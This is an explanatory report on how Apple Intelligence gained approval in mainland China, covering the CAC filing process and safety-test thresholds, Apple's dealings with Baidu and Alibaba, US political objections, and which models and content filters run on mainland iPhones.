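# Apple Intelligence in China: regulatory approval and local model partners

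## Why did Apple need permission, and what does China's process require?

Apple Intelligence is a set of generative AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. They rewrite text, summarise mail and notifications, make images, clean up photos and extend the abilities of the voice assistant Siri. Apple announced them in June 2024, but they stayed off in mainland China because companies must complete a filing (*bei'an*) with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before offering such features to the public there. The CAC published Apple's filing in July 2026, and the mainland version was still in beta in early December.

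Outside China, a request to Apple Intelligence can be processed in one of three places. In the design that Apple (2024) presented on 10 June 2024, an on-device model handles many requests, which never leave the phone. Requests that need more computing power go to larger models on Apple's own servers, called Private Cloud Compute. Apple promised that these servers never retain user data, and that a device will connect only to a server whose software Apple has publicly logged for inspection. Siri can also pass a question to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, after asking the user. Writing Tools, the feature that rewrites and proofreads text, can also use ChatGPT. According to Constellation Research's *Apple's genAI strategy*, Apple told developers that all the models running on its devices or in its cloud were its own, which left ChatGPT as the only outside model.

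All three routes face an obstacle in China, ChatGPT most visibly. The Chinese rules apply to anyone who offers machine-generated content to the mainland public, wherever the computing happens. Replacing ChatGPT with a Chinese chatbot would not have been enough, because Apple's own models, on the phone and on its servers, would still have had no filing.

### What the Interim Measures require

The governing text is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), in English the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC and six other ministries and agencies issued the Measures on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Though interim, they have lasted more than three years. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, still lists them as the framework for generative AI, alongside newer rules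 on labelling and companion chatbots. A full AI statute may follow. The July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, lists a call from the state planning agency to speed up work on one.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers any service that uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It does not cover companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Under Article 22, a "provider" includes anyone who offers the service through a programming interface (API). Two Han Kun lawyers, 解 and 赵 (2023), argue in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a company that wraps another firm's model in its own product may well count as a provider. Apple therefore could not count on a partner to meet all the legal obligations. Calling a service a test version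 does not exempt it either, particularly once it has many testers.

Article 4 requires providers to uphold "socialist core values" and bars their services from generating material that incites subversion of state power or separatism, harms the national image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads violence, obscenity or harmful falsehoods. It also requires steps against discrimination, respect for intellectual property and privacy, and measures to make output more accurate. Article 9 makes the provider legally responsible as a *producer* of the content, so it can't point to another author as a search engine can.

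Article 17 of the Measures contains the requirement that kept Apple Intelligence switched off. A service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must undergo a safety assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm under an earlier regulation from 2022. The Measures do not define the phrase. 解 and 赵 borrow a definition from a 2018 regulation, which lists forums, blogs, chat groups, short video and live streaming, along with other services that give the public a channel for opinion or can move people to act. They report that the safe reading is wider still, and that a service may qualify if it is open to unspecified users or has a comment or posting function. The CAC has since taken filings for phone features, which leaves little force in the argument that a tool for polishing emails is not a forum and needs no filing.

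The 2022 regulation lets a provider file its algorithm within ten working days after the service starts, which makes the filing a notification. For generative AI, the CAC now runs a separate and more demanding procedure, with technical tests, that a company completes before launch. The CAC cites Article 17 as the basis for this procedure and still calls it a "filing", but it works like a licence.

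A company that skips this process risks being punished. Where no other statute sets a penalty, Article 21 allows the authorities to issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Merits & Tree reports that the first phase of a CAC clean-up campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules.

### Does the law ban foreign models?

The Interim Measures do not ban foreign AI models, though people often explain Apple's trouble by saying that Chinese law does. Article 20 applies to services that reach the mainland from abroad and fail to comply, and tells the CAC to have the relevant bodies take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against them. It gives the CAC no grounds to act against a foreign service that complies. Article 23 requires foreign investment in generative AI to follow the foreign investment laws, which implies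 that some foreign investment is allowed. It also requires providers to hold any licences that other laws demand. Article 7 calls for foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications) to come from lawful sources, but does not mention nationality.

Practice has been much less open. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. 解 and 赵 reproduce its explanation to developers that the apps lacked the licences required to operate in China, including one from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A missing licence is different from a ban, though the difference may have mattered little to developers who had built on ChatGPT.

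In February 2024, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, issued a stricter rule. Clause 6(a) of its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) requires a provider that builds on someone else's foundation model to use one that has completed a filing. The clause does not distinguish between Chinese and foreign models, but in effect it shut out every foreign model whose developer had not gone through the Chinese process. It is probably the nearest thing to a written basis for the "ban".

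Foreign companies can get approval for their AI services. The seven phone services that the CAC cleared in July 2026 included Apple's and Samsung's, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). But clearance does not show whose model a service uses. Several Samsung flagships are to carry MiniCPM, an on-device model from the Beijing developer ModelBest, according to Merits & Tree and KrASIA's *ModelBest's on-device AI model is coming to Samsung smartphones*. Samsung's clearance is therefore weak evidence that a foreign-made model can be approved.

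### From the provincial office to the public list

A guide for local firms, the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the route in detail:

1. The company reports to the provincial office of the internet regulator and collects a filing form.
2. It assesses its own model, prepares the documents and sets up test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it finds problems, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
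4. The provincial office forwards a successful application to the CAC, which reviews the documents a second time and conducts its own technical review.
5. The CAC issues a filing number and adds the service to its public list. A company that fails at this level has to begin the filing again.

The documents include the safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company also provides two kinds of test account, one with its additional content moderation on and one with it off. This lets officials compare what users would see with what the model produces on its own.

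The Interim Measures set no deadline for the CAC, so it is hard to tell from the rules how long the process takes. The older algorithm filing has a statutory limit of thirty working days, but 解 and 赵 found that it usually took two to three months in 2023 because companies often had to supply more material.

Registration (*dengji*) is the lighter procedure. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reserves it for applications or features that directly call a model with an existing filing, through an API or otherwise. Local offices handle registration, and according to the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, applicants don't have to submit a safety assessment report. Under either procedure, a live product must display the model's name and number where users can find them. English-language news tends to confuse the two terms. For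 example, MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) uses "registered" for filings.

A button in Siri that passes questions to a Chinese chatbot with its own filing appears to qualify for registration rather than a full filing, and Apple eventually chose Alibaba for that role. A new model running on the phone doesn't call another company's filed model, so it needs the full filing.

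### What the safety tests measure

The assessment follows a technical standard that TC260 first released in February 2024. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The organisations that drafted it included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and the phone maker Oppo, but not Apple.

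Both versions use the same list of 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and largely repeat Article 4, nine concern discrimination, and most of the others cover commercial wrongs and violations of personal rights. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter for sensitive uses such as medical information. The provider builds banks of test questions around these risks, samples questions from them, and counts how many answers pass. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks.

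| Item | TC260, 2024 | State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked-keyword list | At least 10,000, with weekly updates | Same |
| General test questions | At least 2,000 | Same |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | Same |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | Same |
| Pass rate for generated content | At least 90%, in samples of 1,000 | Same |
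| Refusals where the model should refuse | At least 95%, in a sample of 300 | Same |
| Refusals where the model should answer | At most 5%, in a sample of 300 | Same |
| Another firm's foundation model | Must have a filing | No clause |
| Models that run on a device | No clause | Separate section |

The 2025 text keeps the same figures, but only the 90% pass rate remains in the main body as a requirement. The refusal rates and question bank sizes are now in an appendix marked "for reference", though the sizes were already only recommendations in 2024.

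The standard no longer includes the rule on unfiled foundation models. A product built on one would still need at least its own filing, because registration requires calling a filed model, and the rule's removal doesn't show whether the CAC would approve that filing.

A provider that draws the minimum samples puts 1,000 general questions to the model and has people read the answers. The required pass rate is 90%, so up to 100 of those answers may contain a risk. Software checks another 1,000 answers with keywords and classifiers, and up to 100 of those may contain a risk too. The model must also refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and it may refuse up to 15 of 300 that it should answer.

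Suppose the model gives 93 bad answers in the hand-read sample and 88 in the other, and wrongly refuses 9 harmless questions. Its pass rates of 90.7% and 91.2% and its wrong-refusal rate of 3% are all within the limits. But it refuses only 284 of the 300 forbidden questions, or 94.7%, and because the 2025 method requires every expected result, the model fails by one question. With samples of this size, the result depends partly on luck. A model that answers 4% of forbidden questions in the long run, which is within the 5% limit, would still answer more than 15 in about one in seven random draws of 300.

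A company bringing in a model from abroad could not pass both refusal tests by training it to decline anything touching on China. Such a model would do very well on the forbidden questions but fail on the permitted ones. It has to answer nearly all of the permitted questions, which must include some about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs".

A filter alone can't make a weak model pass either, because the 90% threshold applies to "model-generated content", which the State Administration for Market Regulation defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. A good score doesn't guarantee a filing, since providers run these tests themselves and officials run their own separately.

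The section on devices, new in 2025, is the most relevant to phones. The provider must have users activate the service through official channels and must push security updates whenever the device is online. The phone needs a security module that checks generated content against a keyword library, which the provider must update regularly. Mainland iPhones download a filter from a local company. The module must also keep safety logs and support either uploading them or exporting them locally, so a phone does not have to send its logs to a server. That leaves some room for Apple's 2024 promise to keep personal data on the device, though the promise did not mention a log of what the filter caught.

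### How many services have completed a filing

By 31 October 2026, the national total had reached 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Sixteen months earlier, there were 439 filings and 233 registrations (MLex, *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator*, 2025). New filings also rose during 2026, from 48 in January and February (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) to 133 in September and October. On-device phone services make up a tiny share of the total. The CAC had cleared no model specifically for smartphones before July 2026. It accepted seven on-device phone services in July and August (Yicai, *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026) and three more by the end of October.

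## How did Apple come to work with Alibaba and Baidu?

Apple began testing Chinese AI models in 2023, about three years before the CAC cleared any phone service. It first picked Baidu, the internet search company, as its main partner, and later gave the leading role to Alibaba, the e-commerce group that develops the Qwen models. Alibaba confirmed its role in February 2025, but Apple had still not acknowledged the deal by that May. Accounts of Apple's choice therefore rest largely on unnamed people, most of whom spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Reuters and others repeated its reports, so many headlines can trace back to one or two sources.

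### Baidu, the first choice

Baidu had been the default search engine for Apple's devices in China since 2012 and for Siri since 2015, according to TechNode (2024). It also had its own large language model, Ernie 4.0. The negotiations took nearly eight months, so they probably began in spring 2024, before Apple announced Apple Intelligence. Apple had already held talks with Alibaba and another Chinese AI company by then.

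Under the reported terms, Apple paid Baidu for the use of its models and covered the cost of adapting them. The two companies worked on small models for devices and larger ones for the cloud, and Siri was to use Baidu's models to improve its search results. TechNode called the partnership official, but it relied on other media reports and quoted neither company.

By December 2024 Apple's work with Baidu was in trouble. Two people familiar with it told The Information that Baidu's models struggled to understand prompts and to answer accurately in situations common among iPhone users, according to 9to5Mac's *Baidu confirmed as China Apple Intelligence model provider, but privacy concerns mount*. AppleInsider repeats an example from the same report, in which a user asks for a restaurant recommendation. Baidu's model would answer from its training data, while Apple wanted an answer tailored to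 the user. A model can't do that without information about the user, so part of the problem may have been how the two companies' systems were connected.

The other problem was that Baidu wanted to save and analyse iPhone users' requests, which Apple did not allow, according to Profit's *Apple facing hurdles in adapting Baidu AI models for China* (2024), which carried a Reuters summary. A partner that kept the requests would have undercut Apple's privacy promise. But the requests would have shown Baidu where its model was failing iPhone users, so they were the most useful material for making the improvements Apple wanted.

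Apple was also short of time. It had launched the iPhone 16 in China in September 2024 without the AI features, which drew criticism. In that quarter, iPhone sales there fell 0.3% while Huawei's rose 42%, according to the research firm IDC.

Apple and Baidu scrapped their original collaboration because Baidu's progress fell short of Apple's standards, according to The Standard's *Apple is partnering with Alibaba (9988)*, another Reuters summary of The Information's reporting. That explanation concerns the quality of the models, and it is unclear how much the data dispute contributed.

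### Why Apple turned to Alibaba

News of a switch came on 11 February 2025, ten weeks after the reports of trouble with Baidu. *Apple Partners With Alibaba to Develop AI Features for iPhone Users in China* (Liu and Yang, 2025), published in The Information, reported that Apple had recently begun working with Alibaba and that the two companies had submitted jointly developed features to the CAC. Both claims came from one person with direct knowledge of the decision.

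Apple had considered models from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek as well as Alibaba's, according to Business Recorder's *Apple teams up with Alibaba to bring AI features for iPhones*, which drew on the same report. DeepSeek was then the most talked-about AI company in China, having just released models that cost far less to develop than Western ones. Apple turned it down because DeepSeek's team lacked the people and experience to support such a large customer. If that is right, Apple wanted both a strong model and a supplier that could adapt and maintain it at the scale of the iPhone.

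Apple's reasons for passing over Tencent and ByteDance are less certain. Caixin Global's *Apple, Alibaba Join Forces to Bring AI to iPhones in China* (2025) has a digest attached, but it is AI-generated. It mentions that both companies had quarrelled with Apple over App Store commissions, but does not show that the quarrels influenced Apple's decision. It also describes Zhipu, a Chinese AI startup, as too small to serve a client like Apple.

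Alibaba had more to offer Apple than its Qwen models. The Information reported that part of its appeal was its large amount of data on what people buy and how they pay, which could help train models and personalise services. Alibaba may therefore have had less need than Baidu to collect iPhone users' requests, though it is unclear from the reporting what Apple let it collect. Alibaba is also one of China's biggest online retailers, and Richard Kramer, an analyst at Arete Research, told The New York Times (2025) that it could help sell and market iPhones, which none of the AI startups could do on that scale.

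### What Tsai confirmed in Dubai

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said at the World Government Summit in Dubai on 13 February 2025 that Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and chosen Alibaba. "They want to use our AI to power their phones," he said. According to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online, he did not specify whether Alibaba's role would resemble that of ChatGPT elsewhere. Apple did not immediately respond to Reuters.

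Tsai also left open whether Alibaba would be the only partner, according to Gulf News' *Apple’s iPhone will use Alibaba AI in China, Joe Tsai says*. Caixin Global's three sources on the deal didn't make this clear either. The question mattered because Baidu was still involved.

The Standard's *Alibaba to supply AI tech for Apple* reported Tsai as saying that "regulatory issues" obliged Apple to work with Chinese AI companies, and that he expected this to remain true for the long term. His claim goes further than the written rules, and he had a commercial interest in the stricter reading. The Information reported, according to 9to5Mac, that the Chinese government did not treat approving foreign models as a priority.

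The deal offered Apple a way to bring its main new selling point to a market where it was losing ground. Its shipments in China fell 17% in 2024, and its 15% share put it behind Vivo and Huawei, according to the research firm Canalys. Its sales in Greater China fell 11% to $18.51 billion in the last quarter of the year. Many analysts blamed the missing AI features, and Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told analysts that iPhones had sold better in markets that had Apple Intelligence. Later sales weaken that explanation, because Apple's shipments in China rose 24.4% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026, when the features were still unapproved, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China*.

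Alibaba gained a prestigious customer for Qwen and the prospect of more cloud revenue. Its Hong Kong shares rose as much as 9.2% on the day Tsai spoke but closed 2.6% higher.

### Objections in Washington

The deal soon drew opposition in the United States. The New York Times, citing unnamed people, reported on 17 May 2025 that officials at the White House and the House Select Committee on China had asked Apple about the deal's terms, what data the company would share with Alibaba, and whether it would make legal commitments to Chinese regulators. According to the report, Apple's executives could not answer most of these questions at a meeting with the committee in March.

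Some officials feared that the partnership would spread chatbots that censor their answers and expose Apple further to Chinese laws on censorship and data sharing. Others worried that iPhone users would give Alibaba more data to improve its models, which could then help China's armed forces. This second concern depends heavily on what data Alibaba would be allowed to keep, one of the questions Apple had failed to answer.

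Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, criticized Apple for not being open about the agreement and called Alibaba "a poster child" for China's military-civil fusion strategy, under which civilian companies and the armed forces share technology. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned that Apple might help Alibaba improve Qwen because a better Qwen would make iPhones in China more useful and easier to sell.

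Blocking the deal would not have kept Chinese AI off the iPhone. Kramer noted that users could still download AI apps, although the experience would be clumsier than on a rival's phone. *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny* (Yang, 2025) quotes Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée as saying that Apple had "much more to lose than Alibaba" by walking away. Investors still saw a risk to Alibaba, whose Hong Kong shares fell as much as 4.8% on the Monday after the report.

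Apple kept its partner this time, though it had yielded to similar pressure in 2022, when it dropped a plan to buy memory chips from the Chinese manufacturer YMTC.

Alibaba gave the Times no comment. It publicly answered the military allegation a year later, after a more formal accusation on 8 June 2026, when the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, known as the Section 1260H list (Holland & Knight, 2026). An Alibaba spokesperson told Global Times (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026) that the company was neither a military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy. Alibaba sued to be removed from the list, and Baidu also rejected its listing.

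The listing restricts US government contracts with the companies but does not impose sanctions, according to Prothom Alo's *US says BYD, Baidu, Alibaba and other tech giants are aiding China's military*, so it did not by itself forbid Apple to use their models in China. In October 2026, a federal judge gave Alibaba a partial victory, ruling that the government cannot bar companies from Pentagon contracts merely because they use lobbying firms that also represent Alibaba, according to *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). The ruling did not remove Alibaba from the list. In 2027, the restrictions are due to extend to listed companies' products that the Pentagon buys through other suppliers, but this seems unlikely to affect software that Apple offers only to users in China.

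Congress could still go further. In July 2026 members were weighing a bill to restrict American companies' reliance on Chinese AI, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*. Separately, senators from both parties pressed Apple that month to commit by 21 August to avoiding Chinese memory chips, as Mendes (2026) reported in *Apple faces pushback over plans to buy Chinese memory chips*.

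### What is left for Baidu?

Baidu remained part of the project, so reports that Apple had scrapped the collaboration were either overstated or soon out of date. According to MacRumors, other reports from February 2025 already described Alibaba as building the main system, with Baidu contributing on a smaller scale.

On 15 July 2026, the day the CAC published Apple's filing, a Baidu representative told the South China Morning Post that Baidu was working with Apple to develop AI features for Apple Intelligence in China, according to Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026). The statement, as reported, did not say which features. A representative of Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, was more specific, naming Qwen, four Apple operating systems, and text and image generation.

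The details of Baidu's work come only from unnamed sources and a phrase in Apple's beta software. Some accounts say Baidu is working on visual features, while others say search and Siri. In *百度为苹果智能提供AI搜索功能*, people familiar with the matter told 黄 (2026) that Baidu was concentrating on an AI search function that could handle both images and text and would upgrade the Chinese version of Siri. TechNode's *Baidu to power AI search for Apple's Apple Intelligence in China* (2026) gave much the same description a day later, possibly from the same people. In June, a blogger had found the words "Baidu Visual Search" in the code of the second iOS 27 beta.

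The two descriptions are compatible, because a tool that identifies an object in a photo and looks it up is both a visual feature and a search feature. The name in the code also fits such a tool well. Search by image is therefore the best-supported account of Baidu's role. The evidence that Baidu would also improve Siri is weaker, because it comes only from the unnamed sources.

### Samsung's local partners

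Samsung, another foreign phone maker, also turned to Chinese developers. Its Chinese arm formed a partnership with Zhipu, whose technology runs on Samsung phones for the mainland market, according to the digest that accompanies Caixin Global's article. The digest dates the first such phone to January 2024, but it also calls the partnership recent in February 2025, so the year may be wrong. ModelBest is now a supplier too, so Samsung, like Apple, has worked with more than one Chinese company.

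## What runs on an iPhone sold in mainland China?

In the iOS 27.3 beta, Apple's own AI models run most Apple Intelligence features on iPhones sold in mainland China, and Alibaba's Qwen answers harder questions from the cloud if the user agrees. Baidu supplies the default image search. The phone also downloads a content filter from an unidentified Chinese company. On 2 December 2026, Apple still planned to release the features to the public that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

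### Whose model is on the phone?

Many English-language reports give Qwen a much larger role. According to Techlicious' *China clears Apple Intelligence for launch on iPhones*, China requires AI services to use models from locally licensed companies, so Qwen would power the text and image features on Apple's devices. MacDailyNews also credits Qwen with features such as notification summaries and Clean Up, which removes unwanted objects from photos. If these reports were right, Apple would have kept its interface and replaced the models behind it.

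Apple describes the system differently. In its 31 October announcement, quoted in 澎湃新闻's *苹果智能11月4日起对国行iOS用户开放测试，12月正式推出* (2026), Apple says it built the generative models behind Apple Intelligence and presents Qwen as an addition to some features. This is compatible with Alibaba's account in July that users would be able to use Qwen's text and image abilities without switching apps, as reported in TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026).

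On 14 August 2026, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apple had trained a large language model specifically for China in partnership with Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026) called this a departure from Apple's strategy of relying on other companies' models there. Neither company responded to Reuters, and it was unclear how the new model would work alongside Qwen.

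Government records also point to a separate Apple model. Apple needs a network access permit to sell a phone for use on Chinese networks. According to 澎湃新闻, the permit for its folding iPhone Duo lists a separate filing for each of Apple Intelligence, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's image generator. If Apple Intelligence only called Qwen, the lighter registration procedure would probably have been enough.

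Apple's account is therefore more convincing, and early use of the beta supports it. 爱范儿's *实测 iPhone 国行 AI* (2026), a hands-on test by a Chinese technology site, attributes Clean Up and basic rewriting to models on the phone. The site's earlier article, *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), identifies these as the Apple Foundation Models that Apple uses elsewhere, customised for mainland China. This customised version is probably the model Reuters described, although Hüber noted in *Qwen-Chatbot*, just before the beta, that its role in the announced features was still unknown.

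Apple had good reason to train a separate model. The Chinese safety tests cover a model's unfiltered output, so adding a filter to the model Apple uses abroad would not have been enough.

"Apple's own model" may still contain a good deal of Alibaba's work. 爱范儿's *国行iPhone用上AI不远了，揭秘苹果如何打造“中国特供”模型* (2026) compares it with the models that Apple announced in June 2026 for other markets. Apple decided the architecture and training process of those models, while Google contributed model technology and cloud computing. Alibaba may have played a similar role in China by preparing Chinese text, providing computing power or helping with safety training. Apple could also have used a large model to generate training data for a smaller one that fits on a phone.

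These are informed guesses. Reuters did not report where the model's initial weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) came from. The separate filing does not rule out the possibility that Apple started from Qwen's weights, trained the model further and described the result as its own. The origin of the weights would affect how much Apple depends on Alibaba, because Apple could replace an optional chatbot more easily than a model that most of the features need.

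The size of the mainland model is also unknown, but Apple's newest on-device models elsewhere offer a rough guide. According to 爱范儿, the smaller one has 3 billion parameters (weights). The larger has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion for each request, which saves computing power. Models this small can rewrite a paragraph well enough, but they hold much less general knowledge than a large chatbot on a server, and Qwen fills that gap.

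### What does the security mechanism do?

The clearest evidence about the filter is text in the fifth beta of iOS 27, which TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) described in August. The text refers to a "security mechanism" that the law requires and a local company provides. The phone downloads and updates this mechanism automatically. According to TechNode, users' requests stay on the device and are not sent to Apple or the local company.

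It is less clear what the mechanism checks. MacDailyNews says it is meant to filter content, and it is probably the security module that the national standard requires. If so, it screens the model's answers for forbidden words and phrases. It may also screen the user's request before it reaches the model, but the published descriptions are not detailed enough to confirm this or rule it out.

Automatic updates can change the filter without a new version of iOS. If a name became politically sensitive, the supplier could add it to the library within days. A user might then be refused a summary of an article that the phone had summarized before the update, even though Apple's model had not changed.

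Some information does leave the phone. According to TechNode, Apple would collect it anonymously and share it in aggregate, but TechNode's summary doesn't name a recipient. DoNews' *苹果为国行Apple Intelligence启动本地化部署* (2026) describes this as reporting under the law, which would suggest that the authorities receive it. But DoNews labels the item as machine-generated, so it is weak evidence. It is also unclear what Apple would count. It could be the total number of blocked requests, for example, which would not reveal who made them.

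Alibaba is the most likely supplier of the filter. In February 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple's own models would stay on its devices and that Alibaba would "censor and filter AI output" to satisfy the Chinese government, according to BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*. The beta text describes much the same arrangement but does not name the company, and Apple could have changed its plans in the eighteen months after the report.

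If the beta text is accurate, Alibaba (or whichever company supplies the filter) would provide the rules, and the phone would apply them without showing the company what users write. This helps clarify Bloomberg's account, which could be read to mean that Alibaba would inspect users' writing.

### What goes to Qwen?

Qwen takes ChatGPT's place in the mainland version. Users can reach it through Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence, which identifies objects and places through the camera. They can ask about photos, PDFs and presentations, or have Qwen write original text, according to 凤凰网科技's *iOS 27.3测试版上线，国行iPhone可体验苹果智能* (2026). Qwen can also generate images in Writing Tools, 爱范儿 reports.

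The extension is optional. When Siri determines that Qwen could answer a question better, it asks the user for permission before sending it. Users sign in with a Qwen account or their Apple account. The Apple option lets them hide their email address from Alibaba, but Alibaba still receives the question and any photo or document sent with it. People who use a Qwen account can later see their requests in the Qwen app, so Alibaba must store at least those requests.

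爱范儿 tried the extension by asking Siri to plan a four-day trip to Jiuzhaigou, a national park in Sichuan. Siri asked for permission to use Qwen and did not complete the request if the tester refused. With permission, it answered in seven or eight seconds, but the itinerary lacked detail and was much worse than the Qwen app's. The reason is unclear, but the site had heard that Apple uses several Qwen models and will update them over time, so Siri may have been using a smaller, faster model than the app.

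Apple's earlier talks with Baidu ran into trouble over user data, so it matters whether Alibaba may train Qwen on what iPhone users send. Apple's announcement, as reproduced in 3DM's *国行Apple智能官宣落地 接入阿里千问11月4日开启测试* (2026), sets no limit on such training or on how long Alibaba may keep the material, though the terms of the service may. For users who sign in with a Qwen account, Alibaba's terms could matter more than Apple's privacy promises, because they deal with Alibaba directly.

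Apple also prepared the extension for the Mac. In early August 2026 it published a Chinese-language guide for mainland users on connecting Qwen to Siri and Writing Tools on eligible Macs, then deleted it without explanation, according to AsiaOne. The most likely reason is that Apple published the guide too early. Its July filing covered only phones, and the filing's expansion to iPads and Macs became public on 9 November, as 凤凰网科技's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) reports.

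### Two requests, from start to finish

When a user uses Writing Tools to make a curt message to a colleague friendlier, Apple's model on the phone rewrites the text. The security mechanism presumably checks the new version before it appears on the screen. Alibaba may supply that mechanism but otherwise plays no part, and the message does not leave the phone until the user sends it.

爱范儿 tried this with a similar message and found even the friendliest version stiff. The tool worked wherever the tester could enter text, including in WeChat. If the user had instead asked Writing Tools to compose a message from a short instruction, her phone would have sent that instruction to Qwen, which would have written the message.

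To find out what is in a jar of face cream, a user can hold down the Camera Control button to open Visual Intelligence and point the camera at the jar. If the user chooses "Ask" and has agreed to use Qwen, the picture and question go to Alibaba's cloud, and the answer comes back to the phone. "Search" looks for similar pictures, by default through Baidu. Other apps can offer the search too, and 爱范儿 found the shopping app Dewu and a guitar chord app among the choices.

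When a user types "dog on a beach" in the Photos app, the phone searches an index that it has built itself. Building the index can take a day or two after the update. If the user opens one of those photos and asks Siri what breed the dog is, Qwen answers the question.

This explains why some reports say requests stay on the device while others say they go to Chinese servers. The promise in the beta text can apply only to features that run on Apple's own models. MacDailyNews is describing cloud requests when it reports that they go to servers in China and not to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. The servers' location comes from MacDailyNews's account, but it is plausible because Qwen is a Chinese service with its own filing.

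The mainland version therefore has nothing between the phone and the outside chatbot. If a request is too large for the phone, the user has to share it with Alibaba or do without an answer, as the tester found with the trip to Jiuzhaigou.

### Features, phones and the place-of-purchase rule

爱范儿 judges the first mainland release to be close to the version of Apple Intelligence that Apple launched abroad in 2024. The table's list of included features comes mainly from Apple's announcement. Apple has confirmed that the release does not include Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant it announced in June 2026. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Image Playground, Apple's image-making app, and the newer version of Genmoji would also be missing. 凤凰网科技 cites a MacRumors report that the separate Siri app is absent too.

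| Feature | First mainland release | What runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, proofreading and summarising text | Included | Apple's models |
| Composing new text | Included | Qwen |
| Live Translation in messages, calls and conversations | Included | Apple's models, on the phone |
| Clean Up in Photos | Included | Apple's models, on the phone |
| Photo search by description and memory films | Included | Apple's models, on the phone |
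| Notification summaries and priority notifications | Included | Apple's models |
| Mail summaries, priority mail and suggested replies | Included | Apple's models |
| Summaries of recordings and calls | Included | Apple's models |
| Genmoji, which makes custom emoji | Included, older version | Apple's models |
| Visual Intelligence | Included | Qwen for questions, Baidu by default for image search |
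| Typing to Siri | Included | Siri, with Qwen as an option |
| Siri AI | Missing | – |
| Separate Siri app | Missing | – |
| Image Playground | Missing | – |

The largest missing feature is Siri AI, which can read what is on the screen, search a user's messages and photos for context, and carry out tasks across several apps. The mainland Siri has a new look and access to Qwen, but when 爱范儿 tested it, it still struggled with indirect phrasing and could not handle two tasks in one sentence.

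Translation worked better than expected in the same test. Each language required a download of about 2 GB, after which the feature responded in under a second. Clean Up removed distant objects neatly from plain backgrounds but left a blurred patch on grass and pebbles. The test used the first beta, so the public version may do better.

The release covers the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, the iPhone 16 and later models, the iPhone Air and the iPhone Duo. Both the phone and Siri must be set to simplified Chinese or English (Constantin, 2026, *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*). Translating a face-to-face conversation through earphones also requires AirPods 4 with noise cancellation, or AirPods Pro 2 or later. Apple has given no date for the iPad, the Mac or the Vision Pro headset.

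People who bought a supported phone before the launch do not need a new one. In February 2026, a reply to a question on Apple's support forum (天运288, 2026, *appleintelligence怎么哪里打开*) repeated Apple's assurance that phones bought earlier would work with the features once they arrived in mainland China.

Every supported iPhone bought in mainland China runs the mainland version of Apple Intelligence, even when its owner travels abroad. According to 爱范儿, a phone bought elsewhere also runs the mainland version while its user is in mainland China, if the Apple account has a mainland billing address or the phone has no Apple account.

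## Why did approval take until July 2026, and what came after it?

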